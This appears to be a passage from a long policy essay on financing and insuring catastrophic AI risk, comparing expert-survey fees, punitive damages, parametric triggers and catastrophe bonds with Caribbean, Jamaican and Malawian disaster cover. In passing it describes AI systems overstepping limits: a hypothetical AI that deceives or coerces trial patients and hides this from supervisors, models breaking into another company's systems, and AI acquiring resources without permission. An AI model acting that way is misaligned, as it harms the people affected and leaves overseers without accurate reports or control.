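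A fee that rewards precautions is also hard to design. Trout criticises the American nuclear scheme for basing indemnity fees on a reactor's maximum power, which meant that an operator could reduce the fee only by building a smaller reactor. But Trout's own sample survey question refers to "an AI trained on compute x", and a fee based on compute would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one who used the same amount. Individual fees, which Trout also mentions, would solve this problem. But experts would then have to judge each developer's models and safety practices, and few outsiders know enough to do so.

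A rebate for specific precautions might work better. England's public hospitals belong to a pool that pays their negligence claims. In 2018 the pool raised contributions from maternity units by 10 percent and promised to return the extra money to those that completed ten safety measures. The Treasury reports that 57 percent of the hospital trusts completed all ten. An AI scheme could offer similar rebates for security tests or outside audits, without first estimating how much each one reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

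### Paying experts to be honest

Governments cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out which expert was right about it, so they cannot reward experts for accuracy as they can weather forecasters, whose predictions can be checked the next day. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that a payment due after a global catastrophe would not motivate anyone.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, avoids this problem by scoring each person's answer against other people's answers. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the group will choose each one. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula. The first part of the score is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of people who chose the answer divided by the average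 (geometric mean) share that people predicted for it. This part is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is a penalty for inaccurate predictions.

Suppose the agency asks a large group of experts whether a certain kind of model poses a high or low risk. Each expert has seen some private evidence. They all know that this evidence has alarmed either 60 percent or 20 percent of the group, and before seeing it they considered the two cases equally likely.

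An alarmed expert will treat her alarm as a sign that many others are alarmed too. By the rules of probability, she should put a 75 percent chance on the first case, so she predicts that half the group will answer "high". A reassured expert should put only a one-in-three chance on the first case, so she predicts that a third of the group will answer "high".

If the first case is true and everyone is honest, 60 percent will answer "high", but the average prediction of that share will be only 43 percent. "High" is therefore surprisingly common and scores +0.34, while "low" scores −0.34. If the second case is true, "high" scores −0.59 and "low" scores +0.24. No expert knows which case is true, so each has to weight the scores by the probability of each case.

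| What the expert really thinks | Expected score for answering "high" | Expected score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| The risk is low | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Each expert does better by telling the truth, provided the others do too. The agency can pay them as soon as the survey closes.

### Whether the answers would be any good

The experimental evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. Frank and colleagues asked several thousand people online to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Without the truth serum, 43 percent of the reported flips were tails. When people were told that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would win 50 cents, the share of tails rose to 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from honest reports.

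But the researchers did not explain how the score worked. In a similar experiment with dice, people who could see their scores as they answered were not significantly more honest than people who had only heard about the algorithm. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, argues that most tests of the truth serum actually measure whether people become more honest when told that honesty is rewarded. He concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for policy. AI developers would have lawyers and economists to study the formula, so simply telling them that honesty is rewarded would affect them much less.

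Honest answers may also contain little information, because an expert who sincerely reports a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster may be guessing, unlike someone who has seen how a coin landed. The example above assumed that the experts agreed about everything except their private evidence. Lehmann notes that people in real surveys often start from very different beliefs, and AI researchers do too.

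A further problem is that publishing the results would weaken the incentive to answer honestly. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec recognised that honesty loses its advantage when people already know how opinion is divided. Trout would therefore forbid participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand. But the government would run its survey every year, and developers would insist on seeing the results that determined their fees. By the second year, everyone would have a good idea of how the others would answer.

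Collusion is a more serious threat. If everyone agrees to answer "low" and predicts that everyone else will, each person scores zero. In the standard version of the method, the scores of an honest group also add up to zero, so lying doesn't lower the group's total. If the false answers reduced the estimated annual chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a developer's fee would fall from $500 million to $50 million.

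Trout proposes several defences against dishonest survey answers. Independent experts would greatly outnumber developers, and the government would fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. This would remove the most direct reason to lie, but it would also discard the answers of the people who know most about the model, and Trout wanted the survey partly to use their knowledge. The developer's competitors would still influence the fee, and they would benefit from exaggerating the risk.

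The independent majority is the best of these defences, as long as it stays independent. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, have done so or hope to. Survey answers from people with no such ties would be more trustworthy but less well informed.

Even with a good estimate, a government might charge too little for political reasons. Pool Re's fee was too low for years, and New Zealand's ministers postponed a levy increase that the Treasury had recommended. AI developers would lobby against a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a legislature could easily decide that cheap indemnities would help its companies compete with foreign ones. The British Treasury's reforms suggest some safeguards, such as independent checks on the price and a rule that any discount must appear in a department's budget. A legislature could still subsidise developers under these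 rules, but the cost of the subsidy would be visible.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report with Trout as lead author, gives the state a less central role. For the largest AI risks, it suggests a mutual owned by the leading developers, catastrophe bonds and special liability laws, as well as government backstops.

### Weil's alternative: damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. In most lawsuits, the person who caused an injury pays for the harm done, but courts sometimes add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes adding them when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

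Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients. A jury decides that releasing the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

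The main advantage of this approach is that the jury decides after a revealing failure, so it knows more about the system than a panel of experts could have known before the developer trained it. Weil also doubts that a tax on AI risk would work, because an agency cannot measure how much a developer's decision adds to the danger the way it can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide.

But the jury would still have to estimate the 0.2 percent figure, and an estimate of 0.02 percent would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Trout expects such estimates to vary so much between cases that developers might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on better safety.

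American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the harm. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but the objection to very large awards rests partly on the constitutional right to due process, which a state cannot repeal.

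Weil acknowledges that the plan also fails if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first. Even if smaller accidents are fairly common, the awards may be too large for developers to pay. Suppose only one in ten systems with this level of risk ever causes a smaller accident that reaches court. To make developers expect to pay $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion, which could bankrupt many of them and recreate the judgment-proof problem that the award was meant to solve.

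Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would therefore base the award largely on how closely the small accident is connected to the large risk. Preventing deception in general would reduce both risks. A developer could also avoid the lawsuits by keeping its models out of clinical trials, but that would do little to reduce the large risk.

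The two plans also differ in where the money goes. Weil's would make 100 patients very rich but set nothing aside for victims of a later catastrophe. Trout's would raise money for safety research every year and give victims a claim on the government, which they could collect only if a government able to pay still existed.

A government could combine them by raising a developer's fee after a revealing accident. The patients would receive ordinary compensation for their injuries, and experts would set the next fee using what they learned about the model from the accident. This would avoid the legal limits on punitive damages. But the developer would have a strong reason to hide the accident, so the scheme would need a duty to report accidents and penalties large enough to enforce it.

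## Deciding which events count: measured losses, official certification and parametric triggers

A pool's trigger is its rule for deciding which events count and how much it owes for them. After the Canterbury earthquakes, New Zealand's homeowners had to show what each earthquake had done to their houses, and some were still waiting for a settlement 14 years later. CCRIF, the pool for Caribbean and Central American governments, runs a storm's measurements through a computer model instead of inspecting damage, and pays within two weeks.

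### Three kinds of trigger

Under most insurance, the policyholder documents a loss, and the insurer checks the claim and pays up to the policy's limit. Under official certification, a named person or body decides whether an event qualifies, as the US Treasury Secretary does for terrorism. A parametric trigger pays when a measured quantity, such as the air pressure inside a hurricane, crosses a set level, regardless of the actual loss.

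| | Proven loss | Official certification | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years after a large disaster | As fast or slow as the official | Days or weeks |
| Usual disputes | What caused each item of damage, and what it costs to repair | Whether the official should have acted | Whether the threshold was in the right place |
| Who could distort it | Claimants who exaggerate, insurers who underpay | Politicians and those who lobby them | Anyone who controls the measurements or the model |
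| Basis risk | Low | Low if insurers then pay proven losses, but the official may leave out an event entirely | High |

A scheme can use one trigger to decide whether it pays and another to decide how much. Under TRIA, insurers must still work out each customer's loss after the Treasury certifies an attack, so certification adds a step to the ordinary claims process without making it faster.

Basis risk is the chance that a parametric payment differs from the real loss. A policyholder with heavy damage may receive nothing, and one with little damage may receive far more than it lost. A pool has to charge for both errors, although the first gets nearly all the publicity.

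### How CCRIF calculates a payment

In 2004, Hurricane Ivan cost Grenada and the Cayman Islands nearly twice their annual economic output. According to CCRIF (2024), Caribbean leaders then asked the World Bank to help them set up a scheme to provide cash in the first weeks after a disaster, not to pay for rebuilding.

Each government buys separate policies for hurricanes, earthquakes and heavy rain, and chooses three numbers for each policy. The attachment point, *A*, is the loss at which payment begins. The exhaustion point, *E*, is the loss at which payment reaches its maximum. The ceding percentage, *c*, is the share of the loss between those two points that the government passes to CCRIF. If the model puts the loss at *M*, somewhere between *A* and *E*, the payment is:

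*c* × (*M* − *A*)

The policy pays nothing if the modelled loss is below *A*, and *c* × (*E* − *A*) if it is above *E*. Suppose a government chooses an attachment point of $100 million, an exhaustion point of $300 million and a ceding percentage of 25 percent. It can receive at most $50 million in a year. If the model estimates that a hurricane did $180 million of damage, the government will receive $20 million.

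The model combines outside data on the hazard, such as a hurricane's track and wind speed or the amount of rainfall, with a record of the country's buildings and other assets and estimates of how easily wind, water or shaking would damage them. CCRIF pays without checking the result against the real damage. If the hurricane in the example really did $260 million of damage, the government would still receive $20 million, although a perfect model would have given it $40 million. If the model had estimated only $90 million, the main policy would have paid nothing.

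CCRIF has added a small payment for such near misses to its hurricane and earthquake cover. According to CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), a government can receive the payment if the modelled loss is between 50 and 99 percent of the attachment point. A loss of 30 to 49 percent also qualifies if ReliefWeb, the United Nations' disaster information service, has issued an alert for that country and event. Through these alerts, human judgment can correct the model, but only to a limited extent, because the payment cannot exceed the policy's premium. Three members received $724,460 in total from these payments in 2024/25.

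### Premiums, donors and reinsurance

Members paid about $62 million in premiums in 2024/25 for $1.3 billion of cover. Each member's premium depends on how much risk it transfers. Caribbean governments paid about $3.60 per $100 of hurricane and earthquake cover but $12.80 per $100 of rain cover, presumably because heavy rain triggers payments more often.

CCRIF says its premiums are 35 to 50 percent lower than members would pay if they approached reinsurers individually. Some of that saving comes from pooling, but donors have also helped. Japan paid for the pool's design, and its starting capital came from members' entry fees and contributions from Canada, the European Union, Britain, France, the World Bank and others. World Bank grants still help pay for reinsurance. Taxpayers would be much less willing to subsidize AI developers, who are richer than most of CCRIF's members and create the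 hazard themselves.

In 2024/25, CCRIF kept the first $63 million of losses and bought about $349 million of reinsurance above that, divided among separate portfolios. For Caribbean hurricanes and earthquakes, the retained layer and the reinsurance came to $235 million, which CCRIF estimates from its model would be enough in all but the worst year in 700. But members had bought $935 million of cover for those hazards. If several of the largest policies paid in full in the same year, CCRIF would have to use its reserves. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026) puts those reserves at $141 million in May 2026.

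The annual report's summary mentions a further $859 million of reinsurance, but its detailed figures place that sum above the reinsurance. The sum almost exactly equals the cover members had bought minus the money in the lower layers, so it seems to be what the pool might owe beyond that money. A parametric trigger makes claims quick to calculate but does not limit how many arrive together.

### Payments after Beryl and Melissa

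Hurricane Beryl struck Grenada on 1 July 2024 and passed just south of Jamaica two days later. CCRIF paid $84.5 million to seven members, including Grenada's electricity and water companies. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica directly on 28 October 2025 and became the costliest storm in the country's history. Three days later, CCRIF announced a payment of $70.8 million, its largest ever, subject to a final check of the model (CCRIF, 2025). It did not send anyone to inspect the damage first. The following week, it added $21.1 million for rain.

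| Storm and government | CCRIF payment | Estimated cost of the storm | Payment as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beryl, Grenada | $44.0 million | $218 million (physical damage only) | 20% |
| Beryl, Jamaica | $26.6 million | About $200 million | 13% |
| Melissa, Jamaica | $91.9 million | $12.2 billion | 0.8% |

The cost estimate for Grenada comes from GFDRR's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2024), and the one for Jamaica in 2024 comes from Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*. The estimate for Melissa comes from Jamaica's planning institute, as the Jamaica Observer (2026) reported. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* gives a total about a quarter lower for Melissa, which would raise CCRIF's share only to about 1 percent.

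These shares are small, but CCRIF never promised to cover all of a victim's losses. Its largest policy pays $200 million, less than 2 percent of Melissa's cost. The money is more useful than its size suggests because it arrives when a government has few other sources of cash. After Beryl, Jamaica used its payment to clear more than 600 blocked roads and drains and to help over 11,000 vulnerable people. Grenada restored electricity to more than 19,000 customers.

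CCRIF has made 82 payments since 2007, and Reinsurance News reports that it made every one within 14 days. This record is impressive for speed but is weak evidence of accuracy, because it leaves out events for which the pool wrongly paid nothing.

### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Jamaica also buys protection from investors. In 2024 the World Bank sold a $150 million catastrophe bond and provided Jamaica with matching insurance. The investors received interest, partly funded by Jamaica's premiums, and would lose some or all of their money if a strong enough hurricane came close enough to the island. Because the investors paid up front, Jamaica did not have to worry about whether they could pay later.

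The trigger divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes. Each box has its own threshold for the air pressure at a hurricane's centre, which falls as the hurricane strengthens. If a hurricane crosses a box while its central pressure is below that box's threshold, the bond pays at least 30 percent of its value, with larger payments for lower pressures.

Beryl was in one of the strongest hurricane categories as it approached Jamaica, but it weakened as it passed. According to Artemis, its central pressure was measured at 959, 961 and then 965 millibars. The bond paid nothing, but Meenan, a risk finance specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection, calculates that it would have paid at least $45 million if the pressure had been 10 millibars lower or the track 15 kilometres further north. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reports that, according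 to Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's, the pressure was only one or two millibars too high to trigger a payout.

The result angered many people in the region, particularly because Jamaica was paying 60 percent more per dollar of cover than donors had paid for its first bond in 2021. The V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, said such rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. World Bank officials replied that a bond paying out more often would cost more.

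Meenan argues that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. Jamaica had bought the bond for storms expected about once in 42 years, and Beryl was roughly the country's fifth most costly storm in 25 years. Beryl cost the government itself between $85 million and $200 million, which it could have covered with its savings, the CCRIF payment and a $207 million credit line. Jamaica's finance ministry took the same view in its *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments*, which described the bond as protection against an extremely strong hurricane making landfall.

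This is a convincing defence of the bond's threshold, but less so of the jump from nothing to $45 million. Even if no payment was due for Beryl, a storm one millibar stronger would hardly have justified $45 million. A payment that rose gradually from zero would have caused less resentment. It would also give anyone able to influence a measurement less to gain from a small change. Nobody can alter a hurricane's pressure, but this benefit matters a great deal for AI, where people may be able to influence what is measured.

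Melissa easily met the bond's conditions. Nine days after landfall, the company that checks the trigger confirmed that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Including CCRIF's payout, Jamaica had about $242 million from parametric cover, or 2 percent of the storm's total cost.

Jamaica arranged a larger bond in May 2026, covering it for $200 million over four hurricane seasons. The bond has a 3.86 percent chance of paying something each year, compared with 2.34 percent for the previous one. Investors are expected to lose an average of 2.48 percent of their money a year, and they receive 6.75 percent for taking the risk. Jamaica pays about $13.5 million a year for cover that is expected to pay out about $5 million a year. That is expensive, but the previous bond's full payout did not drive investors away, since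 25 bought the new one, up from 15 in 2024.

### The drought that the model missed

Malawi's experience in 2016 was a clearer case of basis risk. African Risk Capacity, a pool that the African Union set up for its members, sold Malawi drought cover for the 2015–16 growing season at a premium of nearly $5 million. The rains failed, and Malawi declared an emergency in April 2016. About 6.5 million people needed food aid.

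The pool's model used satellite measurements of rainfall to estimate how many people a drought would affect. Its estimate, about 20,000, was far too low to trigger a payment. The satellites had worked, but experts found that the model assumed farmers were growing slow-maturing maize, when many had switched to a kind that matures faster and needs rain at different times.

African Risk Capacity corrected the assumption and agreed in November to pay $8.1 million, which reached Malawi in January 2017. The delay removed the main advantage of parametric insurance, which is speed. The payment was also small compared with the nearly $400 million needed for the relief effort.

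The pool was right to pay, because Malawi had bought protection against drought, regardless of how the model described its maize. But the correction set an awkward precedent. Reinsurers set their prices using the original model, and they will charge more if they think a pool may revise it after a disaster. A country with a smaller or less visible drought might also not get the same review. A better rule would specify in advance who can reopen a calculation, what evidence they need and how much they can add, as CCRIF does for its near misses.

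Such loss models would go out of date faster for AI. Malawi's farmers changed the maize they grew over several seasons, but a business can replace its AI model in an afternoon. A pool that estimated losses from last year's pattern of use could repeat the Malawi mistake every few months.

### What a pool could measure in an AI accident

Air pressure is a good trigger because a public agency measures it, neither side can change it, and very low pressure over a populated island nearly always means serious damage. No measure of an AI accident is as good on all of these points.

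| Possible trigger | Who might distort it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that an AI service is unavailable | A provider could restore a minimal service just before the threshold | Harm from a system that keeps running |
| Number of computer systems compromised | Victims could count generously, and a developer could withhold its logs | Severe damage to one vital system |
| Deaths | Few people could hide many deaths, but companies could dispute their cause | Damage to property and finances |
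| Incident declared by a public body | Developers, victims and ministers could lobby it | Incidents that nobody reports |
| Insured losses from AI across the industry | Insurers could classify claims to suit themselves | Losses without insurance |

Outages are the easiest events to measure. In 2023 the reinsurer Hannover Re sponsored a $13.75 million catastrophe bond that pays after a long enough cloud outage. A similar trigger could work well for first-party cover. If a hospital relied on an AI service to schedule operations, a fixed payment after eight hours without it would help the hospital bring in extra staff. But an outage trigger wouldn't cover accidents in which the system keeps running, such as an agent that keeps breaking into other companies' computers, and these may be the worst ones.

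Deaths are harder to falsify, but officials may need months to count them. A threshold of 50 deaths would work much better for an explosion than for a medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice to a million people, because the chatbot's victims would be hard to tell apart from patients who would have died anyway.

A declaration by a public body could cover harms that nobody had thought to measure. It would need a deadline and published criteria, because under TRIA an official can delay a decision by not starting a review. The body should also be independent of the government department that would have to pay. Even then, its officials would face pressure both for and against a declaration, since it would embarrass a powerful company and might release billions of dollars.

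The choice between first-party and liability cover affects who gains from distorting the figures. A business that has bought outage cover might exaggerate its downtime. A developer would often prefer an incident not to count, because counting it would damage the company's reputation and invite lawsuits. But a developer short of money might want it to count if the policy paid the developer directly. A parametric policy could also pay a developer that turned out to owe nothing. Paying the money into a trust for the victims would be safer.

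CCRIF's fisheries policy is designed to get money to individuals quickly. The government lists fishers, boat crews and fish sellers before the season starts, and it must pass the payment on to them. Grenada received $1.07 million for this purpose after Hurricane Beryl. An AI pool couldn't list everyone a model might injure, but it could list the hospitals, water companies and power grids that would need emergency money.

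### Tracing an accident to a model

A Caribbean pool can pay out after a hurricane without determining who was responsible, but an AI pool would have to determine whether an AI system caused the damage and, if it insured developers, whose system it was.

Suppose a city loses power after criminals use an AI agent to find a weakness in the grid's software. The operator had ignored a warning to update the software, and an old transformer then failed. A policy that covered any accident to which AI "materially contributed" would probably include this blackout, but because the criminals and the operator also contributed, a panel or court would have to decide. A narrower policy might require that an AI agent itself sent the command that shut down the grid. Investigators could check that in the records, but the policy would exclude an attack in which the agent wrote the malicious program and a human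 ran it.

The records may also be unavailable. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions. If criminals download a model and run it on their own computers, a company log may not exist.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. The chatbot gives false health information. The company's liability may be fairly clear, but the law has not settled what the American developer owes. Tran argues that insurance can compensate victims without first resolving who was at fault, although it leaves responsibility open.

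A pool could separate the decision to pay victims from the decision about who is liable. It could pay once investigators found that an AI system had probably played a substantial part in the losses, then recover money from the responsible firms after the courts had ruled. Victims would get help sooner, and developers could still face the cost. The pool would need enough money to cover payments until the courts ruled, and it would not recover all of that money because some lawsuits would fail.

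It would also need investigators with the legal power to obtain logs, and a rule that developers preserve them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, recommends a version of both. Governments would require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as American securities rules already do for serious cyberattacks, and insurers would ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

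California's 2025 law on frontier AI offers a possible starting point for defining which events count. Its test for catastrophic risk includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a model does certain things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The figures are clear enough for a trigger, and the conditions exclude ordinary accidents that merely involve a computer. But legislators wrote the test to make developers plan for disasters, so a pool that used it would still have to specify who decides whether a model "materially contributed" to the harm and how soon they must decide.

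### What vague wording cost Merck

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It damaged about 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug maker, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance covering damage to data and software. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for the attack, and many of Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

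Insurers had written such exclusions with armies in mind. They could have added a clause about cyberattacks before 2017 but did not. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, holding that the company could reasonably have understood the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. The last insurers, which were disputing about $700 million, settled in January 2024, days before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

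A small company or an injured family could not afford to wait six and a half years, as Merck did. The insurers lost too, because they had to pay for a kind of attack they had neither priced nor limited.

Lloyd's of London responded by requiring cyber policies from 2023 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks and to set out how insurers and customers would decide whether a state was responsible. The second requirement is more useful for AI, because a policy can specify a panel, a standard of proof and a deadline even when nobody can predict the next kind of accident. Without these, a definition of an "AI incident" could become as outdated as "warlike action" did.

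Policies also need to say how many events an accident counts as. Suppose one faulty update costs each of 1,000 businesses $500,000, and they share a policy that covers losses above $1 million per event. The policy pays nothing if each business's loss is a separate event, but $499 million if all the losses count as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought for years over whether the two plane strikes were one event or two, with up to $3.5 billion at stake. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider specifying in advance what makes separate AI losses one event. The number of events would differ depending on whether losses are grouped by a shared model, a shared flaw or a shared attacker.

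### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. After a defined AI catastrophe, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation.

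The money would be safe even if the accident bankrupted the developer. This is a large advantage over California's earthquake pool, which relied on promises from its members. Governments could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

Reti and Weil consider the same choice of triggers that disaster pools face. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measured trigger, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the event might not cause any harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set level. That would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame, though someone would still have to decide which losses were due to AI. This option would also spread the cost of one developer's failure over the others.

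They favour a mixture for the first bonds. A measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would prevent a false alarm from costing investors everything, but victims would wait as long as they do in an ordinary lawsuit. The scheme would work better if it released perhaps a tenth of the money at once for urgent needs, though some of these payments would be mistakes.

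The price is partly a guess. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty. The resulting yearly cost of 10 to 14 percent is five to seven times the expected loss, compared with 2.7 times for Jamaica's new bond. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover, which is at most 1 percent of a $50 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would be useful, but it would still cover at most 10 percent of such a loss.

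One of the main attractions of hurricane bonds is that a storm in Jamaica has little effect on share prices. AI bonds would lack this advantage, because an AI catastrophe could cause the shares of AI companies to collapse just as the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would help some hedge funds, but it would make an already expensive bond cost more.

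They also argue that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would be informative, because it might mean the risk is higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But it might also mean that investors could not understand the trigger or did not trust the developer's figures. Those investors would have no record comparable to the more than a century of hurricane tracks that investors in Jamaica's bonds could study.

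To give investors something similar, Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices that would raise or lower what the developer pays. It would draw on the work of organisations that already test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to accept outside audits and publish figures on their risks.

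Trout, Weil and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the ways to cover the largest AI losses, but their analysis shows why such bonds would not avoid the expense of assessing the risk. Someone would still have to collect incident data, model how failures spread and test each system's safeguards, and the models would soon be out of date. Several of these tasks are public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who haven't paid for them. A developer selling a $100 million bond would have little reason to fund research that its competitors could use for free.

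Frequent changes in the risk would also make AI bonds costly to maintain. Jamaica can fix its trigger and price for four hurricane seasons because hurricane risk changes slowly. A four-year AI bond issued today would have to cover systems that nobody has built. Investors would probably insist on a bond lasting a year or less, or on the right to reprice it after each major release. The developer would have to pay for a new assessment every time.

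## Moral hazard: whether cover weakens precautions

A developer with insurance against an accident has less to lose from one, so it may take less care to prevent it. Economists call this tendency moral hazard. Researchers have looked for it among insured householders and mostly not found it. But unlike a householder facing a flood, an AI developer can make the accident itself more likely.

### How insurance changes a choice

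Moral hazard can arise before or after a loss. An insured owner may not bother to buy flood barriers, and after a flood may leave wet carpets on the floor or hire an expensive builder. According to *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an insured AI developer might test a model less thoroughly before release and, after an accident, wait too long to fix or restrict it.

Charity hazard is taking less care, or buying less insurance, because one expects public aid. Adverse selection is a separate problem because it doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. People who already face more danger are more likely to buy insurance, so an insurer's customers are riskier than the population it based its prices on. Moral hazard and adverse selection both leave the insurer with high claims, but rewarding precautions helps only with moral hazard.

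Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. Barriers costing $300 a year would halve the damage, which reduces the expected loss by $500 a year, so an uninsured owner would gain by buying them. More generally, let *c* be the yearly cost of a precaution, *b* the expected loss it prevents, *s* the share of that loss the policyholder would bear, and *d* the discount it earns on the premium. The precaution pays for itself if

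*sb* + *d* > *c*

With full insurance at a fixed premium, *s* and *d* are both zero, and the owner saves nothing by buying barriers. If the owner bears a fifth of any damage, the barriers save the owner $100 a year, which is still too little to justify buying them. But the insurer would save the other $400, so it could offer a $250 discount and make the barriers worth buying.

A householder's share is never really zero. No policy replaces family photographs or makes up for six months in a hotel.

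### The American flood programme

The National Flood Insurance Program is an obvious place to look for moral hazard, because for decades it undercharged many owners and kept paying when their houses flooded again. Congress allowed lower rates for buildings older than their community's flood map, and the owners of these buildings paid, on average, less than half the premium that would have reflected their full risk.

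The programme counts a house as a repetitive-loss property if it has had at least two claims of more than $1,000 within ten years. Around 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that these properties accounted for 1 percent of policies but 25 to 30 percent of claims.

These owners were not necessarily careless, since raising a house above flood level can cost more than $100,000 and the policy contributes at most $30,000, usually only after serious damage. But cheap insurance can encourage people to live where floods are likely. If these owners had paid the full price of the risk, more of them would have had reason to move, and fewer people would have wanted to buy their houses.

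The programme borrowed about $17 billion from the Treasury after the hurricanes of 2005, and more after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt in 2017. After another loan in February 2025, the programme owed $22.5 billion.

The debt is good evidence that premiums were too low, but it is a poor measure of moral hazard. Marcoux and Wagner (2023) note in *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy* that disaster losses are extreme and correlated. A few hurricanes could therefore have put the programme in debt even if every owner had been careful.

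The programme does require precautions, many of them through local governments. A town can join only if it makes builders raise new houses in high-risk zones to at least the level that floodwater has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. If repairing an older house in such a zone would cost half its value or more, the owner generally has to bring it up to the same standard.

In October 2021, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, began a pricing reform called Risk Rating 2.0. Prices had depended mainly on a house's flood zone and height. They now also reflect its distance from water, the kinds of flooding it faces and the cost of rebuilding it. In 2023 the GAO reported that the median premium was $689 a year and would have to rise to $1,288 to match the risk. The law limits most increases to 18 percent a year, so the GAO did not expect 95 percent of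 policies to reach the full price until 2037.

This limit protects owners from sudden bills, but it delays the reward for precautions. Suppose a house had the two median prices, and its owner made changes that cut the full price from $1,288 to $900. The next year's premium would be $813 with or without the changes. In the second year, the owner would pay $900 instead of $959, saving $59. The owner would not save the full $388 until the fourth year.

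The number of policies fell from about five million in 2021 to about 4.7 million in 2024. Higher prices probably explain part of the fall, especially as new customers have to pay the full price from the start. But the number had been declining since 2009, and the reform also made some policies cheaper. Owners who give up cover may rely on federal aid instead, so raising prices to reduce moral hazard can increase charity hazard.

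### Whether insured households take fewer precautions

Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) tested for moral hazard directly in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*. They applied four statistical models to household surveys from Germany and the United States, covering two kinds of natural hazard, to examine how having insurance related to taking precautions. They found no moral hazard, although they thought adverse selection might be present.

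One likely explanation is that cautious people both buy insurance and protect their homes. Wharton's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017), a summary of related research, reports that people who highly valued being prepared were more likely to want flood insurance, and that households bought it for peace of mind.

But differences in caution can also hide moral hazard. Suppose 60 percent of cautious owners would install barriers without insurance and 50 percent with it, while 20 percent of careless owners would install them in either case. If 80 percent of insured owners are cautious and only 20 percent of uninsured owners are, 44 percent of insured homes will have barriers, compared with 28 percent of uninsured ones. Insurance will seem to encourage precautions, although its only effect was to make cautious owners less likely to install barriers. Researchers can adjust for caution,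 but only as well as their surveys measure it.

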